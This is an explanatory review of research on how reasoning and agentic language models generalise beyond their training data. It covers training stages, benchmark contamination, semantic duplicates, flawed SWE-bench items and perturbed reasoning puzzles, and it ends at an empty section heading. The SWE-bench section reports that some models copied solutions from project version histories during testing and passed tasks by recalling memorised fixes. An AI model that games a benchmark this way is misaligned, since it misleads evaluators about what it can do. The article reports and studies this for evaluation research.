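# Evaluating generalisation of reasoning and agentic language models beyond their training distribution

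## What does it mean to generalise beyond a training distribution?

In machine learning, generalisation is a trained system's ability to handle cases that its training did not include. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. For such a model, the new cases may be questions to answer, programs to write or tasks to carry out on a computer. A model's training distribution is the range of texts, tasks and environments it learned from, and how often each occurred. The model generalises beyond that distribution when it still performs well on material that differs from it in an identifiable way.

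Interest in the subject grew with reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before they answer. The early ones improved most in mathematics and programming, where software can check the result. Soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, Interconnects' *Why reasoning models will generalize* predicted that the gains would spread well beyond those two fields, arguing that working step by step suits the way language models process information. It also predicted ample evidence of this by the end of that year. Testing such a forecast requires knowing what data a model learned from, which is complicated because developers train current models in stages and change the data at each one.

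### From raw text to an agent

Most developers keep their training data secret, but the Allen Institute for AI does not. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of developing a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across as many as 5.9 trillion tokens, largely crawled text and academic papers. Midtraining keeps the same objective but uses a narrower set of 100 billion tokens that leans towards mathematics, code and question answering, with some worked reasoning. A short further stage teaches the model to handle long documents. Other developers choose very different mixes. For example, the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a midtraining stage of 1.15 trillion tokens, about 80% of them synthetic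 and split roughly evenly between Korean and English.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Olmo 3 was trained on about 2.3 million of these answers, and other models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the reasoning in them. Ettinger and colleagues then trained the model on 200,000 pairs of answers, each with a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. Many developers of open reasoning models skip this step.

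In reinforcement learning (RL), the last stage, the model writes its own answers and training strengthens whatever produced the good ones. For Olmo 3 a program does most of the marking. It compares a mathematical answer with the reference, runs code against test cases, or checks whether a reply obeys the constraints in the prompt. General chat, about a fifth of the roughly 105,000 RL prompts, goes to another language model for a score. The model answers each prompt several times, and the weight on answer $i$ in a group of $G$ is its reward minus the group's average:

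$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

If three of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.375, so training pushes the model towards those three with weight 0.625 and away from the other five with weight 0.375. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. With this kind of RL, the model therefore learns only from problems it already solves some of the time, so the effective training distribution depends on what the earlier stages achieved.

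A language model by itself only turns text into text. An agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps and receives the results. It needs a harness, the software that formats the model's inputs, runs its tools and manages its memory. In a common pattern called ReAct, the model writes some reasoning and then an action. The harness passes the action to the environment, then adds the environment's response, called an observation, to the model's input for the next turn. This repeats until the agent finishes or runs out of turns.

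The environment is the system the agent acts in. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) breaks an agent's task down into instructions, states, the actions open to the agent, the observations it can receive, a transition function that determines how each action changes the state, and a reward function that scores the outcome. One of the paper's environments is WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the agent reads a customer's request, searches, browses and buys. The running example will be an agent trained by RL in WebShop.

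### Familiar to one stage, new to another

Olmo 3's RL prompts cover mathematics, code, instruction following and chat. The model's trillions of tokens of crawled text almost certainly include many shop pages, but none of these RL categories involves navigating a shop's pages to buy something. An online shopping task would therefore be unfamiliar to the model even though the topic is not. Language coverage is also uneven. The only multilingual collection in Olmo 3's SFT data supplies about 4% of the examples, whereas Korean makes up half of Solar Open's midtraining data.

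It is hard to tell from a large model how much this matters, but a small experiment isolates it. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models of 100 million parameters entirely on synthetic word problems. Each problem starts as a graph of quantities that depend on one another. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty, and a template supplies the story, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The pretraining data contained story type A at every length from 2 to 20 operations, but story type B only with two operations. The researchers varied the amount of B. RL then used equal amounts of A and B at all lengths.

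When B problems made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, RL failed to carry the skill over to B, even though B problems filled half of the RL data. At 1%, it succeeded on problems of up to 20 operations. Performance was measured by pass@128, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 128 attempts. The 1% threshold comes from tiny models on artificial problems, so there is no reason to expect the same figure elsewhere. The result does show that it is not enough to ask whether a type of problem was in the training data. The longer B problems were new to pretraining but common in RL, and RL's success depended on a small share of simpler B problems in pretraining.

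In related work on agents, *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that when RL concentrated on one domain, performance stayed stable on other domains that an earlier midtraining-style stage had covered, but dropped on domains it had not covered.

### What "out-of-distribution" means

Much of the vocabulary for these distinctions comes from GenBench, a taxonomy that Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, built and applied to 449 papers on natural language processing. The journal version, *A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP* (2023), classifies more than 700 experiments. It places a study on five axes:

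- the motivation: practical use, comparison with human cognition, whether the model learned the intended task, or fairness;
- the type of generalisation: compositional (new combinations of known parts), structural (new grammatical forms), across tasks, across languages, across domains, or robustness to accidental patterns in the data;
- the type of shift, in the statistical sense below;
- the source of the shift: natural differences between collections, an artificial split of natural data, a generated test or training set, or generated data throughout;
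- the locus, meaning the stages between which the data differ, for instance pretraining and test, or fine-tuning and test.

The joint distribution of inputs $x$ and correct outputs $y$ splits into two factors, $p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$. If training and test share both factors, the test is in-distribution. Under covariate shift, only the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, changes. Under label shift, only $p(y \mid x)$ changes, so the same input can have a different correct output. For example, "it doesn't run" is negative in a software review but positive in a mascara review. A full shift changes both factors. For the shopping agent, new products are a covariate shift. A shop where the usual button buys an item immediately, instead of adding it to the basket, is closer to label shift, because the same screen now calls for a different action.

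Hupkes and colleagues added another category, "assumed shift", for studies that assume the training and test data differ without checking, often because the training data are not public. They found that the share of such studies was rising. Nearly every outside test of a frontier model (one of the most capable systems of its time) makes this assumption.

An item is in-distribution if it comes from the training distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it differs from that distribution in a stated respect. The respect must be stated because any new item differs from the training data in some way. GenBench formalises the idea as a property of the data and a rule that sorts items by that property. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues sorted problems by the number of operations. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Problems with 11 to 14 were "OOD-edge", where the pretrained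 model still solved some within 128 attempts, and those with 15 to 20 were "OOD-hard", where it solved almost none.

### Two measures

The generalisation gap is a model's accuracy on in-distribution items minus its accuracy on out-of-distribution (OOD) items of matched difficulty. A model that scores 90% on the in-distribution items and 65% on the OOD items has a gap of 25 percentage points.

Matching the difficulty is the hard part. Suppose a model gets each step of a calculation right 98% of the time, whether or not the problem is of a familiar length. It will solve about 82% of ten-step problems and 67% of twenty-step ones. That 15-point drop is no evidence of a failure to generalise, because longer problems give the model more chances to make a mistake.

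The transfer ratio is the improvement that training produces on tasks or environments it left out, divided by the improvement on those it included. When Xi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in WebShop, its score rose by 57.91 points there and by an average of 4.75 points in four other environments, a ratio of 0.08.

The ratio should be reported with the two gains used to calculate it. When the same model was trained on SearchQA, a question-answering environment with a search engine, the ratio was five times as high, at 0.40, mainly because the gain on SearchQA itself was small, at 14.93 points. The gain elsewhere was only slightly larger, at 5.91 points.

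A model can also do well on one measure and poorly on the other. If pretraining had already made a model good at everything, its generalisation gap would be small, but later RL in one environment might not improve its performance elsewhere, so its transfer ratio would be near zero.

### Changes of language, task and environment

A model in use can meet a change of language (human or programming), of task (its wording, length, combination of parts or subject) or of environment (the observations, the permitted actions, the rules or the harness). The WebShop agent could meet all of them:

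| The agent's new situation | What differs | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| A customer writes in Swahili | The language of the request | Language |
| An order lists nine requirements instead of three | Length and combination of conditions | Task |
| A new shop with the same controls | Products and page text, hence observations | Environment, mildly |
| The old shop through a new interface | Names and format of actions, layout of observations | Environment |
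| A harness that keeps only the last few pages in memory | What the model sees at each turn | Environment |
| A laboratory simulator | Observations, actions, rules and the job itself | Environment and task |

The last row corresponds to SciWorld, a real text simulator in which an agent handles instruments and materials to carry out multi-stage experiments. Liu and colleagues make their main distinction between the third row and the last. They count a move from Amazon to eBay as in-domain, and require a cross-domain test to change the tools, states or goals substantially. They add that much of the published evidence for "RL generalization" comes from shifts like the one from Amazon to eBay.

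GenBench covers these kinds unevenly. Its cross-lingual type corresponds to a change of language, and its other five types mostly fall under a change of task. It has no type for a change of environment, which is unsurprising because the systems it surveyed mostly took in text and returned text or a label.

A task can be harder than the training tasks without being out of distribution. Xi and colleagues sorted WebShop orders into easy and hard, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on the easy ones gained 60.1 points on the hard ones. The shop, its pages and its controls were the same for both.

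### Three ways to establish that something is new

**Researchers can train the model themselves on known data.** Zhang and colleagues could say exactly what each stage contained because they generated all the data and kept each stage's data separate. Researchers can also intervene in a realistic pipeline. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) repeats midtraining, SFT, preference training and RL for OLMo 2 1B, an earlier Allen Institute model, and gives a treated model and a control the same post-training settings. But it starts from a published checkpoint that had already processed about 4 trillion tokens.

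This method gives the strongest evidence that training caused a result, but it leaves open whether the result holds at larger scale. A model with 100 million parameters trained only on arithmetic stories must learn a skill from those stories, whereas a model trained on much of the web may learn the same skill from text the experimenter never thought to check.

**One approach is to construct test items that are very unlikely to have appeared in the training data.** *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 programming problems in five esoteric languages, including Brainfuck, which has eight commands, and Shakespeare, whose programs read like a play. In May 2026, GitHub listed 684,596 repositories under the topic Python, 2,028 under Brainfuck and 11 under Shakespeare. The top models solved every problem in Python. The best score in any esoteric language was 11.2%, by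 GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, with documentation in the prompt and up to five attempts to repair each program.

An unknown part of this gap of almost 89 points reflects the difficulty of the languages rather than the limits of the models. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that the languages are awkward by design, and an experienced human programmer would also do far worse in Brainfuck than in Python. We can also only infer that the languages are new to the closed models, because nobody outside the companies can inspect the training data. The scarcity of public code is used as a proxy for scarcity in training. Hupkes and colleagues raise the same doubt about made-up words, a classic device for testing grammar, since without the training data one cannot be sure that a model was never trained on them.

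Evaluators can test a model on items that were written after its training ended or kept secret. LiveCodeBench, for example, keeps releasing new programming problems, so a model can be tested on those written after its training. Using later items guards well against contamination, the presence of test items or close equivalents in the training data. But it relies on the developer's account of when training stopped, which must cover the stages after pretraining too. Later items may also differ in subject from earlier ones, so a lower score can reflect that change rather than a weakness in the skill under test. Outsiders cannot read the items in a secret set, so they cannot judge for themselves how unusual those items are.

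### New items and new kinds of item

If a test item was published after a model's training cutoff, or was kept private, this establishes only that the model has not seen that particular item. The model may still have seen similar items in training. For example, a school exam that reuses last year's questions with new numbers still tests kinds of question that students could have practised.

For decades the standard test in language processing had this weakness. Researchers shuffled a collection, trained on one part and tested on the rest. The test items did not appear in training, but they came from the same source and shared its quirks. Scores on GLUE, a popular set of language-understanding tests, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 in less than a year. Meanwhile, other researchers found models that could often tell whether one sentence contradicted another by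 reading only the second, because the people who wrote the examples had tended to put words like "not" in the contradictions. A random split cannot expose this kind of shortcut, because the shortcut works equally well on the training and test data.

Searches for overlapping text have the same limitation. Ettinger and colleagues removed post-training examples that shared at least half of a test item's eight-token sequences, apart from false alarms such as stock phrases. This catches copies and light edits, but it would miss a thorough paraphrase or a training problem with the same structure and a different story.

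How much success on a new kind of item shows depends on how broadly we define the kind. If the WebShop agent correctly buys a kettle that appeared in none of its training orders, it can't have done so by recalling the order. If no training order involved kitchen goods, success also rules out reliance on habits specific to kitchen goods, but the agent may still depend on where this shop puts its search box. Testing that would require a shop with a different layout.

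## Why can a high benchmark score hide poor generalisation?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Its score shows how well a model handles new cases only if the items are new to the model and the answers are scored correctly. Either condition can fail, and the score alone won't show it.

### Copies and disguised copies

Exact contamination means that the training data contain a test item word for word. Developers usually look for it by searching for overlapping text, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) compared the published procedures for nine models and model families. Every method described in detail compares wording, typically in runs of 10 to 20 words or tokens. Google mentions a check for meaning in its Gemini 2.5 report but does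 not explain it.

A search of this kind misses semantic duplicates, which are training items with the same content as a test item but in different words. For example, one exercise in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, is to write a function that computes the volume of a sphere. Olmo 3's training data include a function that does the same in another programming language, and the two texts share almost no words. Spiesberger and colleagues call the presence of such duplicates in training data soft contamination.

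They searched for duplicates of test items in Olmo 3's training data because those data are public. They checked 1% of the pretraining and midtraining text and all the later training data for the Instruct version. An embedding model converted each text and test item into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had vectors pointing in similar directions. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Almost no pair with a similarity below about 0.35 was a true duplicate, but only roughly 60% to 85% of pairs above 0.8 were, so they used similarity only as a first filter. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, then read the closest pairs and judged whether each was a duplicate.

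The share of test items for which Spiesberger and colleagues found duplicates varied widely by benchmark. They found none for MuSR, a set of murder mysteries that software generates from trees of facts. For ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles, Olmo 3's RL data contained exact copies, including solutions, of at least 49.5% of the puzzles and at least 70% of the larger ones. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during RL, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies are probably the reason, though they did not retrain the model without them. About 78% of 468 contest problems from the site CodeForces had at least one semantic duplicate, as did every MBPP test item.

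The last two figures depend on a broad definition of "duplicate". In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the problem statements differed and only the algorithm that solves them was the same. In one MBPP exercise, the task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. In the matching training text, it is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. The same method solves both, but the solver has to recognise that. So the 78% is not the share of problems that a model could answer from memory. Within the broad definition, however, the figure is probably too low, because the search covered only a hundredth of the pretraining text and the judge missed real duplicates more often than it flagged false ones.

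### Gains on items the model never saw

Finding duplicates does not show that they raise scores, so Spiesberger and colleagues tested the effect by fine-tuning Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter Instruct model. They split three benchmarks in half and trained the model on duplicates of one half, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark for each: True Detective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP. All figures are percentages.

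| Benchmark | Duplicates used | Before | Duplicated half | Other half | Related benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3, 27.7 |
| MuSR | Same facts, new story | 66.0 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 28.3, 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1, 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrased | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1, 49.3 |
| MBPP | Exact | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3, 49.2 |
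| MBPP | Reworded task, new solution | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3, 67.0 |

On MuSR, Olmo 3 gained about 20 points on mysteries it had trained on and just as much on mysteries it had not. Training on texts that resembled MuSR items but were not duplicates changed little. On ZebraLogic, training on paraphrased puzzles barely helped, and training on puzzles that the researchers had also shuffled and moved to new subjects lowered accuracy to 28%. Results on ZebraLogic and the third benchmark are harder to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on copies or duplicates of many items in both, so the half left out of training in this experiment was already contaminated.

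The quality of the worked solutions also affects accuracy. When a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the solutions for MuSR, accuracy ended at about 82% instead of 86% or 87%. Duplicates on the open web will often come with a poor solution or none.

In that experiment the training set consisted of nothing but duplicates. A second one tried a realistic dose. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP item, and applied that rate to MuSR, which had no natural duplicates to confuse matters. They took 10,000 ordinary SFT examples and replaced 500 of them with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 mysteries. A clean run kept all 10,000, and another run used exact copies instead. These are the accuracies after ten passes through the data:

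| Base model | Half of MuSR | Clean | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Duplicated | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Other | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Duplicated | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Other | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Duplicated | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Other | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

The model trained on semantic duplicates scored 13 to 17 points higher than the clean model on the mysteries that had been duplicated, and 10 to 11 points higher on those that had not. This Olmo 3 result is the weakest of the three, because the two models scored the same on the unduplicated half after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the clean model got worse.

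The dose of duplicates is also less realistic than it sounds. It comes from beginners' programming exercises, which are very common online, and because all 125 mysteries received duplicates at once, 5% of the training data had the form of a MuSR mystery. An appendix to the paper reports only tens to about a hundred duplicates per MBPP item among about 350 million texts, which would imply a far lower rate, although the judge read only a limited number of matches for each item. The experiment shows that a few hundred duplicates in a fine-tuning set can raise scores on items they do not duplicate. It is much weaker evidence of how much duplicates have raised any released model's score.

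Spiesberger and colleagues still call the gain generalisation, with good reason. A model that had only memorised would improve only on the duplicated half. These models also improved on mysteries they had never trained on in any wording, so they had learned something that carries over. "Shallow" means that it carries over only to duplicates and other items from the same distribution, which is less than someone would expect if they read a MuSR score as a measure of reasoning in general.

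The evidence that the gains don't extend beyond the benchmark is weaker than the evidence for the gains themselves. Olmo 3 scores close to chance on True Detective, and a test that is far too hard for a model is unlikely to reveal improvement. The contaminated Qwen3 model did improve modestly on it. Training on reworded MBPP tasks also raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points, which shows transfer to a different, though similar, benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against reading their work as a debunking, since they consider benchmark gains partly shallow but not illusory. They also raise an objection to the whole project: if developers can bring every common task into the training distribution, shallow generalisation may be all that most users need. They answer that developers should then say they are doing this, and that filling in between known cases may still not match real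 generalisation in practice.

### When training on the test set makes no difference

If similar items are enough to raise a score, keeping the test items out of training protects less than one would hope. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, measured how much less. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training split and another, the "oracle", directly on its test split. Both then took the test. For a training method $A$, the Oracle Performance Gap (OPG) is

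$$\mathrm{OPG}_A = \frac{P(M_{A,\text{test}}, D_{\text{test}}) - P(M_{A,\text{train}}, D_{\text{test}})}{P(M_{A,\text{test}}, D_{\text{test}})}$$

where $P(M, D)$ is the single-attempt accuracy of model $M$ on data $D$. A large OPG means that training on the test items themselves gives a clear advantage, so the test contains something that the training split does not teach. An OPG near zero means that it gives none. Unlike the generalisation gap, which compares one model's scores on two sets of items, the OPG compares two models on the same items, so the difficulty matches by construction.

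The main experiments used Qwen2.5 Instruct models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The benchmarks were MATH (competition problems), GSM8K (school word problems), DeepScaler (a mixture of competition mathematics) and HeadQA (Spanish medical exams). These are the figures for the larger model:

| Benchmark | Starting model | RL on training split | RL on test split | OPG for RL | OPG for SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
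| MATH | 68.80% | 74.04% | 74.00% | −0.05% | 34.58% |
| GSM8K | 88.40% | 91.72% | 91.87% | 0.16% | 4.66% |
| DeepScaler | 35.70% | 42.36% | 42.64% | 0.66% | 36.04% |
| HeadQA | 52.24% | 75.20% | 75.60% | 0.53% | 32.01% |

A model trained with RL on the test set did no better on it than one that had never seen it. The gap stayed below 2% with another RL algorithm, with Llama-3-8B and on three further question-answering benchmarks. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training and test splits of these benchmarks are so alike that holding out the test questions no longer means much. A score of 74% on MATH cannot show whether a method taught general mathematical skill or fitted the model to MATH.

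The SFT column is a less clear contrast than it appears. On MATH, even the SFT oracle, which was trained on the test split, scored 64.20%, lower than the starting model. On HeadQA, the SFT oracle's published accuracy matches the starting model's to two decimal places at both model sizes, which looks like a copying error.

The near-zero gaps may also arise because RL is a poor way to memorise a test. It gives a model very little information about any one item, essentially whether each attempt was right. When Spiesberger and colleagues used SFT on exact copies, two Qwen models reached 99% and 100% on those items. The RL oracle reached only 74% on MATH, so its score is not the upper limit of what training on the test could achieve. A tenth of the MATH training split was already enough for 73.64%. This would fit a model that mostly learned to use skills it already had, and almost any batch of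 mathematics problems might be enough for that. If so, the gaps reflect RL as much as the benchmarks. Even then, we learn little from a good score on the held-out items that we would not learn from a good score on the training items.

The results also don't exclude earlier exposure. Chen and colleagues cite the rise in scores after RL as evidence against leakage into the starting model. The rise shows that the model had room to improve, but not whether Qwen2.5's own training data included MATH problems.

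### Three tests beyond the ordinary split

To find out what the matching scores concealed, Chen and colleagues varied the difficulty, the distribution and the rules of the problems.

For the difficulty test, Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted MATH problems into five levels, and the researchers trained a separate model on each level. The 7B models had nearly the same average over all levels (78.6% to 80.1%), but on the hardest level, the model trained on that level scored 64% and the model trained on the easiest scored 52%, no better than the starting model. The higher-scoring model had already seen these problems in training, so some of its advantage is familiarity. On a balanced set of new problems, the 7B models differed much less at the hardest level (47.5% to 55%). The 3B models differed more, scoring 32.5% after training on the easiest problems and 47.5% after training on the hardest, up from 22.5%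 before this training. The scores on the new problems move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests about 40 problems per level, and the researchers used accuracy on this same set to choose which version of each model to report.

For the distribution test, Chen and colleagues again used embeddings. They picked 2,000 of 44,785 problems from the centre of one cluster, trained a model on them with RL, and sorted the remaining problems into five bins by distance from that centre. Compared with the starting model, the trained 7B model gained 7.25 points on the nearest bin, then 6.5, 5 and 1.25, and lost 2.5 on the farthest. The 3B model went from a gain of 2.25 points on the nearest bin to a loss of 3.75 on the farthest. Each bin's test had only 80 problems, so a loss of 2.5 points amounts to two problems. The steady decline at both sizes is therefore better evidence than the loss on the farthest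 bin. An ordinary random split would mix all five bins and give one average gain, which would hide the decline.

The counterfactual test changes a rule of mathematics and includes the new rule in the problem. In one problem, addition and subtraction come before multiplication and division, and the model has to find the value of $(3x-2)/(x-2)$. The worked answer uses $x=0$, so the numerator is $3 \times (0-2) = -6$ and the answer is 3. The model applied the usual order and answered 1. The 7B model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on altered ones, and the 3B model's from 64.2% to 36.0%.

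Three doctoral students checked 50 of the altered problems and judged over 93% of them unambiguous and solvable, so flawed problems can account for only part of the drop. The test shows that models with good MATH scores often revert to a familiar rule, but Chen and colleagues report no counterfactual scores for the models before RL, so it can't establish that RL caused this. An unfamiliar rule may also be harder to apply, for people as well as models.

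### Exposure and faulty items in SWE-bench

Unlike the tests discussed so far, one of the most widely used tests of programming agents had unreliable scoring, and it had also leaked into training data.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from bug reports and feature requests that developers of 12 open-source Python projects had already resolved. An agent receives the report or request and the code from before the fix, and it must change the code so that hidden tests from the developers' own fix pass. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

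The best published score then rose from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months and seemed to be levelling off. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% the tests insist on details that the request never mentions. One imports a function called `get_annotation`, so any solution that gives the function another name fails.
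- In 18.8% the tests check for extra functions. One request describes a single bug, but its tests cover the three bugs that the original developers fixed together.
- The remaining 5.1% had assorted other faults.

The 59.4% covers only the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which were ones o3 tended to fail. That is 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no agent could pass those by honest work, the highest fair score would be about 84%, only three points above the best model at the time. Flawed problems could therefore have caused many of the failures that seemed to show the models' limits. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page that now marks the benchmark as flawed, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the items contained errors.

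GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the request does not ask for. GPT-5.2's chain of thought stated that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem for up to 15 turns, while other models checked the replies and whether GPT-5 had given away the answers itself. All three models reproduced details of some original fixes, in places word for word. Gemini did this for one problem when given only its identification number.

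This proves exposure to particular problems, but OpenAI does not estimate how many points that exposure added. The audit does show that the two faults interact. A test that requires a name the task never mentions fails a competent agent that has never seen the fix and passes one that remembers it. When a familiar benchmark is compared with a new one, exposure raises the first score and broken items lower the second, so the gap can look like poor generalisation even if the model's skill is the same on both.

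OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, Scale AI's harder successor. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages. Within eight months the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026 OpenAI audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks), and a panel of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken.

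The best model scored 80.3%, but a model that failed all of the broken tasks could have scored at most roughly 70%. The best model must therefore have passed at least about a third of them. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests were too lax, so an incomplete fix could pass. In other cases, a model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered it. The pass rate alone does not show which of these happened.

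An agent can also find the answer during the test. A project's version history may include the later fix, so Epoch AI deletes the history after each request and cuts off network access. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from such histories.

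### What new and secret items leave open

To keep exact copies of test items out of a model's training data, evaluators usually use items created after the model was trained or keep the items secret. Both methods work well, but a later model may train on the newer items, so evaluators need to keep creating more.

Neither remedy excludes semantic duplicates. A contest problem from this month can have a new story and an old algorithm, which is the most common kind of duplicate that Spiesberger and colleagues found for CodeForces. They recommend continually changing benchmarks because these are harder to duplicate, but their MuSR results suggest a limit to this advice. Training on duplicates of one half of the benchmark raised scores on the other half by 10 points or more. Next month's items from the same source are in much the same position as that other half, so scores on them may rise too.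 This is an inference, because nobody has yet run the experiment on dated or private tests.

Keeping a test private has the same weakness when a public training set resembles it. On MATH, a model trained on the training split scored as well as one trained on the test split, so hiding the test would have made no difference. A private test protects more if its items also differ in kind from the public ones, as those in ARC-AGI-3's private environments are meant to. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, because an evaluator who tests a hosted model has to send the questions to servers that the model's developer or a partner controls.

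New or hidden items can be just as faulty as old ones, and hiding them makes the faults harder for outsiders to find. The engineers who audited the two SWE-bench sets needed access to the requests, the tests and the original fixes. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write programming tasks specifically for testing, in place of tasks that software extracts from project histories. Its benchmark GDPval already uses a similar approach for professional tasks, which experts write in private and trained reviewers grade. This reduces exposure and avoids brittle test code, but it takes a great deal of skilled labour, and outsiders still have to trust the tasks and the grading.

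## Do models still solve familiar problems when the details change?

Researchers can test whether a model depends on the exact text of a problem by changing only the details. A structure-preserving variant has new names, numbers, order or setting, but the steps to the answer are the same and no harder to carry out. The original and the variant form a matched pair, meaning they differ in one controlled respect. A model that has learned the method should do equally well on both. In Chen and colleagues' counterfactual test, by contrast, a changed rule made the usual method give the wrong answer.

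### The Alice in Wonderland problem

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, built their study on one short question. Alice has $N$ brothers and $M$ sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? He has the same $M$ sisters as Alice, plus Alice herself, so the answer is $M+1$. The researchers filled in the numbers in four ways:

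| Variation | Alice has | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 brothers and 6 sisters | 7 |
| 2 | 2 sisters and 4 brothers | 3 |
| 3 | 4 sisters and 1 brother | 5 |
| 4 | 4 brothers and 1 sister | 2 |

Each model received each variation at least 30 times with each of three instructions: solve the problem, think carefully and double-check, or output only the answer. The overview covers 58 conventional language models, which had no special training in long reasoning. Only five got more than 20% of the answers right on average. Without the answer-only instruction, the best were GPT-4o at 58.9%, Claude 3 Opus at 50.7% and GPT-4 at 48.0%.

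GPT-4's average accuracy does not show how much its results differed between variations. Over 60 trials of each variation, it was right almost every time on variation 4 and almost never on variation 3, whichever instruction it received. The usual wrong answer to variation 3 was 4, which counts Alice's sisters but leaves out Alice. Because models repeated this mistake consistently, taking the most common answer from many attempts would not have helped.

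### Reasoning models do better but still fluctuate

The original question had been public since May 2024, so Nezhurina and colleagues tested reasoning models on less exposed versions. In AIW Friends, Alice has male and female friends instead of siblings. The text adds that everyone mentioned is friends with everyone else and has no other friends. One of Alice's male friends therefore has $M+1$ female friends. This version has six variations. The table compares average accuracy on it with scores on two much harder mathematics tests, all in per cent:

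| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | AIW Friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 64.7 | 89.0 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 58.8 |
| R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 53.7 |
| o1-mini | 63.6 | 90.0 | 52.9 |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 69.0 | 90.0 | 7.0 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 0.3 |

The last model failed on practically every variation, so its 0.3% reflects a consistent error rather than a fluctuation. Most of the larger models' scores fluctuated between variations. On AIW Plus, a longer question about cousins, R1-Distilled-Llama-70B scored nearly 100% on two variations and below 40% on another.

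Reasoning models still did far better than conventional ones. On average across AIW Friends and two harder problems, the largest conventional models scored well below 20%, most reasoning models with 32 billion parameters between 30% and 60%, and o1-preview and o3-mini above 70%.

AIW Colleague Circles gives the cleanest comparison because only one number changes between its variations. Alice has three male and $M$ female colleagues, Bob has a small circle of his own, and a woman named Matilda belongs to both circles. The question is how many female colleagues Matilda has, and the answer is again $M+1$. o3-mini was right more than 90% of the time when $M$ was 1, but less than 10% of the time when $M$ was 6. The drop for o1-preview was smaller, from above 80% to below 60%.

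### Could noise, arithmetic or wording explain the spread?

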